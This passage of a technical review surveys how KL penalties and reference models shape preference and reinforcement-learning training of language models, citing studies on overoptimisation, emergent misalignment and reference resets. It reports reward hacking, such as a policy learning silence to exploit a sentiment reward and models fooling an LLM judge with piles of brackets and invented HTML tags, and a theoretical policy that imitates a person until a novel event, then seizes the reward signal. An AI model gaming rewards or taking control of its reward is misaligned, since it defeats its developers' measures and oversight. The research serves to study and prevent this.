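Song and colleagues added a KL penalty, measured on fresh, unlabelled responses, to give DPO some of this protection. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts, the penalty raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% with DPO alone to 50.5%, and reduced the divergence from the reference from 69 to 49.

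Training on new pairs also improves coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that keeps its reference fixed but draws each new batch of pairs from the current policy. Each sufficiently large batch moves the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative. To reach an error of ε, this method needs a number of samples proportional to ln(1/ε), whereas any method limited to samples from the starting model needs a number proportional to 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, these terms are 4.6 and 10,000. Both are multiplied by the same coverage factor, so poor initial coverage increases the number of samples needed by either method. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

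Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that better exploration can reduce the number of responses that need a reward label, but not the number that the model has to generate. In the worst case, the number of responses generated is at least roughly the smaller of exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest reward, and the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a response to the reference's. For the one-in-a-million response, this bound is about a million at β = 0.05. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, because the optimal policy itself gives the response only 2% of the time and missing it matters little.

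Rewarding partial progress can make rare good behaviour much easier to learn. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied simplified models with a single correct response per prompt. If the base model gives that response with probability α, learning it takes roughly 1/α reward checks. If the base model does no better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the response's length. Rewarding each correct step removes the exponential growth. With ten steps and ten options at each, this cuts the number of checks from about 10 billion to about 100, ignoring constants.

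### Does the base model limit what reinforcement learning can reach?

Researchers also disagree about the effect of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker marks answers right or wrong. Some think it only makes a model more reliable at what the base model could already do, while others think it can add new abilities.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. But a language model normally gives every text some tiny probability, so this standard is almost impossible to meet, and no finite test could confirm it. In practice, researchers disagree about what happens within tens, hundreds or thousands of attempts.

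The best-known case for sharpening is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

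Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that more questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

If training only sharpened the base model, sampling more selectively from that model should give the same gains. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but sampling from a sharpened version of the base model gave no consistent gain. They recovered 90.5% of the improvement by using the trained model's preferred token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differed. Making the base model begin with "Alright",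 the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% alone.

This counts against the idea that training uniformly strengthens the base model's existing preferences. The base model may still be able to produce the solutions, since a few different choices at the right points could also occur by chance over many attempts. The sampling method also performed poorly on long answers, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

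*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how both sides can be right. Qu taught small models two operations on strings of digits and tested them on sequences combining both. The models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but they had seen the two combined only when Qu added some worked examples.

| Model and worked examples of combinations | pass@1 before and after training | pass@64 before and after training |
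|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, none | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

Qwen didn't improve when it had no successes to learn from. When it had a few, it improved at both one attempt and 64 attempts, which is more than pure sharpening would predict. When it had many, most of the gain was at one attempt. Gemma also scored zero on the test problems, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and that was enough for it to improve, so a score of zero on a test set doesn't prove that training will fail.

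*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training concentrates on solutions that already work and may narrow what a model can solve, while prolonged training can widen it. The survey in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, a long-training project, kept extending what its model could solve on some difficult tasks, but the gains levelled off on others.

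Puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that a rare behaviour may need many times more training. When the right switch appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of the 30 runs on the standard budget learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as many as the researchers had predicted by counting successful groups. For a switch ten times rarer, they estimate that half of the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original budget.

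## Does staying close to a trusted reference keep a model safe?

The safety argument for the KL penalty is that responses the reference almost never produces should stay rare in the policy, because producing them often would make the divergence large. If the reference gives a response zero probability, any policy with a finite divergence from the reference must also give it zero probability.

But language models rarely give any text zero probability, and the protection is weaker for behaviour that is merely rare. Let p be the reference's probability of producing some harmful kind of response, and q the policy's. The divergence is then at least

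q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the reference model has a one in a billion chance of producing some behaviour. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the reference (nats are the unit when logarithms are natural) could produce that behaviour about 0.7% of the time. At 1 nat the figure rises to about 6%, and at 10 nats to about 52%. Staying close to the reference therefore protects well against behaviour that the reference rules out completely, but it protects against other behaviour only if the policy stays very close.

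Some other measures of closeness protect even less. Total variation distance, for example, adds up changes in probability regardless of how rare each response was before. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. They consider KL divergence the better choice, but object to the reference models developers measure it from.

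### When the reference only predicts a trusted person

Developers may trust the people whose behaviour is in the training data, but the reference is a model that predicts those people, so a policy can stay close to it and still do things they never would. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but an imitator trained on their behaviour gives pressing it a 1% chance. Training minimises KL(person ‖ imitator), which here is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the imitator scores well. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite because the policy sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

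This is Proposition 1 in Cohen et al., and the construction works however small the imitator's error is. Imitation training penalises a model heavily for missing things the person does, but only lightly for giving some probability to things the person would never do.

A 1% error might be tolerable if the policy only copied it, but reinforcement learning can amplify it. Theorem 1 describes how much freedom an optimiser has, using Solomonoff induction as an idealised imitator. It considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour, and gives a program n bits long a prior weight of 2^−n.

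For any program that predicts the person well, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximising reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, because their predictions have been the same so far. The second program is longer, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a way of searching for high-reward actions. If that description took only 20 extra bits, the second program would have about a millionth of the first one's weight.

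The same is true of every program the imitator considers. When the event happens, the imitator must therefore leave roughly a millionth of its probability on reward maximisation. A policy that then maximises reward diverges from the imitator by at most 20 ln 2, or about 14 nats, no matter how long it continues. It can imitate the person until the event without adding to this divergence.

This matters for safety if the highest-reward behaviour is harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal. The imitator leaves many possibilities open, which is useful in a Bayesian prior, but a safe policy has to rule out some actions.

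More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe. After a million recorded situations, the simplest event that has never occurred is probably more complicated than it was after a hundred. But by Proposition 2, this complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the passage of time as the event. Some very large numbers, such as 10 to the power of a billion, have short descriptions, so there is always a future time that is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

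The theorem doesn't give a usable safety limit for present models. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and a realistic description of the event and the search might take far more than 20 bits. At 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, which is much looser than the budgets in the paper's experiment. The theorem also shows only that a harmful policy can fit within a budget, and training might not find it.

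### Mixtral and the silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the Mixtral-8x7B base model as the reference. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the policy's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

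An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. The researchers therefore designed the policy so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the policy used almost its whole budget on the same strategy but only partly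 succeeded.

In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 89% of cases and better than the 10-nat teacher in 85%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the divergence budget, silence became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10. A low average divergence per token can therefore accompany a complete change in behaviour, so the total over the conversation is more informative.

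A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from the people who produced the training data than from Mixtral. They didn't measure this, though, and Mixtral's training text doesn't come from a trusted source. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can exploit simple behaviours that an imitator doesn't rule out. It doesn't test whether the best-rewarded behaviour tends to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward.

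### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose one plausible model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator gives "yes" 60% and "no" 10%, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time.

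If the set contains a correct model of the person, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a policy that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the person. In the button example, the correct model assigns zero probability to pressing the button, so the imitator does too, and no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as one from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

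The main drawback is the human time required, especially in new situations, where the plausible models disagree most. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proved in 2022 that the cubes of the probabilities of requesting human help at each step add up to a finite number. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this. It falls to 1% by step 10,000, but it implies about 200 requests by then, and the total grows without limit. Including more models makes the set more likely to contain the correct one, but it also leads to more requests.

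Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because all the models might miss the same possibility. A policy that stays this close to human behaviour may also lose some of the benefits of superhuman ability.

### Does closeness limit the damage from a faulty reward?

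The reward can be wrong even when the reference is trustworthy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the damage from optimising a flawed reward grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels were too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The researchers used it to label comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised a policy against the proxies.

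The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data delayed or reduced the fall.

A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in these experiments, even though the argument for one seems good. Policies at the same divergence had about the same gold score whether or not training had included a penalty. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence to get similar gains than best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A limit on divergence that is safe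 for one method may therefore be wrong for another.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It also found that the formula fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how large the KL budget, K, should be for a given number of preference comparisons, M. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). In their theoretical model, M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. The data can't support any further gain once K reaches roughly log M, so ten times as many comparisons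 justify only about 2.3 more nats. Moving further than the data supports risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. These tests used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of responses, so the budgets may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

Developers can also build caution into the reward model itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty greatly improved the policy when used with an ordinary reward model, but was unnecessary with one trained to give low scores where it might be overestimating. At least in that experiment, staying close to the reference had been compensating for the ordinary reward model's overestimates.

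### Rare but enormous reward errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

Suppose the reference's chance of producing a response with a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. If a policy produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference, its average reward rises by at least 10, but its divergence from the reference is only 0.15 nats. If the rewards are above 100,000 instead, a rate of 0.01% is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no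 divergence, while nearly all its responses are no better than the reference's.

If the reward model's errors are light-tailed, a small divergence from the reference allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall instead. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent, because responses that exploit a reward model may be bad for the same reason that they score well.

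"Catastrophic Goodhart" looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models and mostly found light-tailed, roughly normal distributions. It also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score extremely high. The best sequence scored about 1.9 above the average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart, in which a model earns very high reward without getting better while staying close to the reference, wasn't a practical problem for these reward models, though a stronger search might have found worse sequences. Capping the reward prevents the problem.

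*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the log of the average of π_θ/π_ref over the policy's responses, whereas KL is the average of the log. In the example above, the order-2 divergence rises from about 11.5 to 16.1 as the policy moves to rarer responses, while KL falls towards zero. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the reward gain for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In its experiments, with both artificial heavy tails and attacks on the reward model, a Rényi penalty kept the learned reward closer to the true one than a KL penalty did.

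*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives a closely related measure from ordinary reward-model error. It bounds the error in the policy's average reward by the reward model's typical error on its training data, multiplied by a factor for how far the policy has moved from those data. If a policy always gives a response that made up 1% of the training data for that prompt, the factor is 10, so a typical error of 0.05 could become 0.5.

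To keep training stable, developers often cap each response's log-ratio, which reduces noise but changes the objective. If the true log-ratio is 30 and the cap is 10, the policy receives a third of the intended penalty. The cap applies to responses that the reference almost never gives, and the safety case depends on penalising those responses heavily.

### Protection during narrow fine-tuning

Developers can also use a KL penalty when customers fine-tune a model that already behaves well. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

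Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They added a KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the training texts. GPT-4o-mini judged the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain.

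| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to general questions, no penalty | Same, β = 0.1 | Misaligned answers in the training domain, no penalty | Same, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty reduced broad misalignment by more than 90% in each case, even though it never applied directly to the general questions. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. The penalty also reduced the narrow behaviour that the data taught, by between 31% and 62%. That behaviour was harmful here, but Kaczér and colleagues count the reduction as a drawback because a customer may have a legitimate reason to teach a model something unusual.

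Weaker penalties were more selective with code than with medical advice. At β = 0.03, the model trained on code kept almost all of the narrow behaviour while its broad misalignment fell by 87%. The model trained on medical advice also kept the narrow behaviour, but its broad misalignment fell by only about half. The right β therefore depends on the training data, which a company offering fine-tuning may not know in advance.

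The side effects were worst on harmless tasks that contradicted the original model's habits. One task swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, but fine-tuning with the penalty reached only 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, another unfamiliar task, the penalty did no harm. Accuracy was 45% with it and 42% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy fell from 91% without a penalty to 88% at β = 0.1 and 61% at β = 1, which was below the model's 66% before training.

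Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing in 5% ordinary safe examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average and left the narrow behaviour intact, although the models gave more incoherent answers than with the KL penalty. The method still compares models, but to choose training data rather than to restrain every change.

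Most of these figures come from single training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure it almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. The protection a KL penalty provides may be just as easy to lose. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread.

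## Should the reference stay fixed during reinforcement learning?

A fixed reference penalises every change to the policy since training began, including clear improvements. In a long run this may hold back further learning, so some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which is called a reference reset. Others use a moving average of the policy as the reference, or train without a reference.

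### What published recipes do

| Practice | Recipes |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference | OpenAI's instruction-following GPT-3 (2022), Tülu 3 (2024) |
| Occasional resets | DeepSeekMath (2024), DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL (2025), OAPL and KARL (2026) |
| Current policy as the reference | Kimi K1.5 and K2 (2025) |
| Moving average | EMA Policy Gradient (2026) |
| No reference | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 (2025), GLM-5 (2026) |

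Most of this list follows the review in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) adds GLM-4.5 to the recipes without a KL penalty, and Lambert adds GLM-5.

The Kimi models are hard to classify. Their training minimises the squared difference between β log(π_θ/π_t) and a response's reward minus the average reward, where π_t is the policy that generated the current batch. There is no separate KL term, but the log-ratio in the loss ties the new policy to π_t. Ackermann and colleagues say Kimi K2 keeps a KL penalty, Huang and colleagues count it as resetting its reference, and Lambert says it has no reference policy. All three descriptions are defensible because the reference is just the model that produced the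 latest samples.

Updating the reference as a moving average avoids sudden jumps. If each step mixes 1% of the policy's weights into the reference, the initial model still makes up 37% of the reference after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. Elastic Reset, an earlier method from 2023, instead periodically resets the policy to its own moving average and restarts that average from the initial model, which therefore keeps some influence.

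Moving references also appear in work on other questions. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a moving reference, which it describes as standard practice, while training models to reason more briefly.

### Resets in a long training run

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from the NVIDIA team behind ProRL, gives the most detailed account of when to reset the reference. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU hours. They kept a KL penalty, but with β at only 0.0001. They argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models, which have to change a lot to learn step-by-step reasoning. They started from a distilled model that could already reason coherently, and found that the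 penalty stabilised training and kept the model's outputs varied.

As training went on, however, they saw the KL term take up more of the loss and the updates shrink. Whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving, they could reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy. They also cleared the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that set the size of each update.

The clearest evidence comes from the first of the team's eight runs. When they extended it without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset both the reference model and the optimiser and continued with the same settings, scores kept improving. Because they reset both at once, this doesn't show how much the new reference contributed. Later runs are even harder to interpret because the team also changed the data, the rewards, the number of samples per prompt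 and the maximum length.

It is also odd for such a weak penalty to dominate. At β = 0.0001, a response's log-ratio would have to reach 10,000 nats to cancel a reward of 1. For a response at the 8,096-token limit, that is an average of more than 1.2 nats per token. Liu and colleagues' formula for estimating the divergence can produce very large values when a token becomes much less likely than under the reference, so it may have caused some of the spikes they saw.

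Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *FABSVer*. They trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and judge their own solutions, with and without a reset every four epochs, and changed nothing else.

| Model size | Problems solved: fixed → resets | Correct self-judgements: fixed → resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25.6% → 26.6% | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| 3B | 33.3% → 33.9% | 70.8% → 77.0% |
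| 7B | 42.6% → 44.1% | 71.1% → 73.7% |

Resets helped at every size, but the gains in problem solving were small. Pan and colleagues explain the gains with an inequality showing that the policy's average reward can't exceed its KL divergence from the reference plus a constant that depends on the reference. If the divergence stops growing, this upper limit on reward stops growing too.

The limit is probably too loose to matter. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference is right 30% of the time. The constant is then ln(0.7 + 0.3e), or about 0.42. Once the divergence passes 0.58 nats, the limit is above 1, which the average reward can't exceed anyway. The divergence could just as well stop growing because the policy has stopped learning for some other reason. A smaller β with the fixed reference might have helped as much, but Pan and colleagues didn't test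 one.

### Resets and a smaller β have the same optimum

In theory, resetting the reference should do nothing that a weaker penalty can't. Suppose that training is divided into stages, that each stage reaches its optimal policy, and that this policy becomes the next stage's reference. Applying the formula for the optimal policy repeatedly gives

π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(r/β) = π_0 exp(2r/β)

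π_k ∝ π_0 exp(kr/β) = π_0 exp(r/(β/k))

where π_0 is the original reference. After k solved stages at strength β, the policy is therefore the same as after one run against the original reference at β/k.

In the earlier example, the reference's odds of response A against B are 1 to 10,000 and β is 0.1. One stage gives A about 1.5% of the two responses' combined probability. A second stage brings A to 69% and a third to 99.7%. A single run at β = 0.033 would have the same optimum as the three stages.

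With enough resets of the reference, the effective penalty approaches zero, and the original reference affects only the relative odds of responses tied for the highest reward. If the reward model is wrong about which responses are best, repeated resets lead to the same wrong responses as training with almost no penalty.

### Resets on summarisation and instruction following

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether the equivalence holds in practice. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts, using a variant of GRPO. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. In the runs with resets, the current policy replaced the reference model every 200 steps. They then used the gold model to compare each policy's summaries with reference summaries from the dataset.

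| Model | Win rate before RL | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The smaller Pythia model did better with resets than the larger one did with a fixed reference. But resets helped less where the fixed-reference result was already better, with gains falling from 16 points for the weakest result to zero for the strongest.

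A badly chosen β doesn't explain the gap. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried six values between 0.03 and 0.08 with the fixed reference, and none matched resets, which used β between 0.2 and 0.4. They also compared a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06 with a reset run at β = 0.3. By step 1,200 the reset run had completed six stages, equivalent to using a fixed reference with β = 0.05. The two policies scored about the same on the reward model used in training, as the equivalence predicts, but the reset policy scored much higher on the gold model.

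They then kept the original reference and lowered the penalty from β in the first stage to β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third and so on. If every stage reached its optimum, this schedule would give the same policies as resets. It did clearly better than a constant β, but not as well as resets. Part of the benefit of resets therefore seems to come from loosening the penalty gradually, and part from having a nearby reference. Longer stages generally worked better still, although 400 steps per stage took too much compute to use throughout.

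The advantage largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preference labels and judged the results. The 0.5B model had a win rate of 16.9% with a fixed reference and 17.4% with resets, compared with 27.6% and 27.1% for the 1.5B model and 52.8% and 49.2% for the 3B model. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5B model, including supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling, to get three results for each method, which averaged 30.4% with a fixed reference and 30.6% with resets.

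One possible reason is that resets had little time to work. The 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 steps, enough for two resets at the usual interval, and Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early if its training win rate had peaked.

### When does a reference help at all?

On AlpacaFarm, using some reference was clearly better than using none. Without a KL penalty, the 3B model's win rate was 44.2%, and the 1.5B model's was 21.7%, barely above the 20.6% it had before reinforcement learning.

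On the GSM8K mathematics problems, whether the reference should stay fixed depended on how the responses were graded. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, once with a program that checked the final answer and once with a small language model as judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Both grading methods also gave some reward for correct formatting.

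| Source of reward | Model | Accuracy before RL | No KL penalty | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When trained with the judge and no penalty, models learned to fool it with piles of brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5B model ended up far worse than before training. The fixed reference prevented most of the damage. When models were trained with the program, which is much harder to fool, the reference lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the 1.5B model's.

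Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β for this experiment, and a value below 0.05 might have hurt the 0.5B model less. The penalty probably slowed the model's learning more than it changed the optimum, because a correct answer earned 2 points, and at β = 0.05 a reward gap of 2 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of the better response by e^40 relative to the reference. They also didn't try resetting the reference on this task.

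Recipes that dropped the KL penalty, such as DAPO and Olmo 3, fit this pattern, since they rely heavily on rewards from automatic checks. They normally still clip their updates, which limits the incentive to make a response much more or less likely based on one batch, but clipping doesn't keep the policy close to any earlier model over the whole run.

### Are resets better because they find flatter optima?

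Ackermann and colleagues base their explanation on how reward models fail. They assume that the true reward changes smoothly, so responses that mean nearly the same thing deserve nearly the same score. If the reward model scores two such responses very differently, at least one score must be wrong. A policy is more likely to produce such pairs at a sharp optimum, where small changes to its weights lower the reward a lot, than at a flat one, where they barely lower it.

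The argument gives a lower bound on the reward model's extra loss, compared with a perfect reward model, when it predicts preferences between the policy's responses:

extra loss ≥ 2 [σ(K) − σ(D)]² P

Here P is the probability that two responses from the policy are similar but have scores more than K apart, and D is the largest true difference between similar responses. If D is 0.1, K is 2 and P is 10%, the extra loss is at least 0.025. Random guessing gives a total loss of 0.69, so this error is small on average, but an optimiser can concentrate on the pairs that cause it.

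Measurements on Pythia 1B fit this account. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradients became large. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradients shrank, the optimum became flatter, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. The next stage effectively began with a better reward model, even though nobody had retrained it. This would also explain why longer stages helped.

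If flatness is what matters, training should be able to target it directly. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty and its reference model with a penalty on the size of the gradient. On AlpacaFarm, this raised the win rates to 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes, higher than with either kind of reference. On GSM8K, it beat both training without a penalty and training with a fixed reference in all four settings. The gradient penalty added little training time, since generating responses takes far longer than updating the model.

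These results are good evidence that avoiding sharp optima helps, but weaker evidence that resets work for this reason. The proof assumes continuous actions, and text has no obvious measure of distance between responses. A flat optimum can also be wrong. If a reward model overrates every long answer, small changes to a long-winded policy won't reveal the mistake. And in the three 1.5B runs on AlpacaFarm, resets beat the fixed reference only with the most accurate reward model, where avoiding reward errors should have helped least.

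### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues explain resets without assuming any error in the reward. They show that training on a perfect reward can cause what they call coverage collapse, in which the best response becomes rarer for a long time even while the average reward rises.

Suppose a model gives the best response, with a reward of 1, 20% of the time; a slightly worse response, with a reward of 0.95, 70% of the time; and a useless response, with a reward of 0, 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.865. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable score, and a gradient step changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times its reward minus the average reward, or p × (reward − 0.865).

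The best response's reward is further above the average than the runner-up's, but the runner-up is much more common, so the runner-up's score rises more than twice as fast. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward has risen to 0.876, while the probability of the best response has fallen from 20% to 19.8%.

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which training makes the best response much rarer. The base model needs at most six samples on average to produce it, but during training that number grows exponentially with 1/√ε before the average reward settles within ε of the maximum. A response that the policy almost never gives contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the reward plateaus for an exponentially long time. They use exact gradients and give each response its own parameter, which rules out unlucky samples and interference between responses as causes.

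A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty's coefficient β has to be roughly as small as ε for the final policy to get within ε of the maximum reward. The penalty gives a bonus to a response that has become rarer than it was under the base model, but the bonus is only β times the log of the ratio between its base and current probabilities. If the best response has become a million times rarer and β is 0.01, its bonus is about 0.14. Even this bonus has little effect, because the gradient multiplies it by the response's tiny probability.

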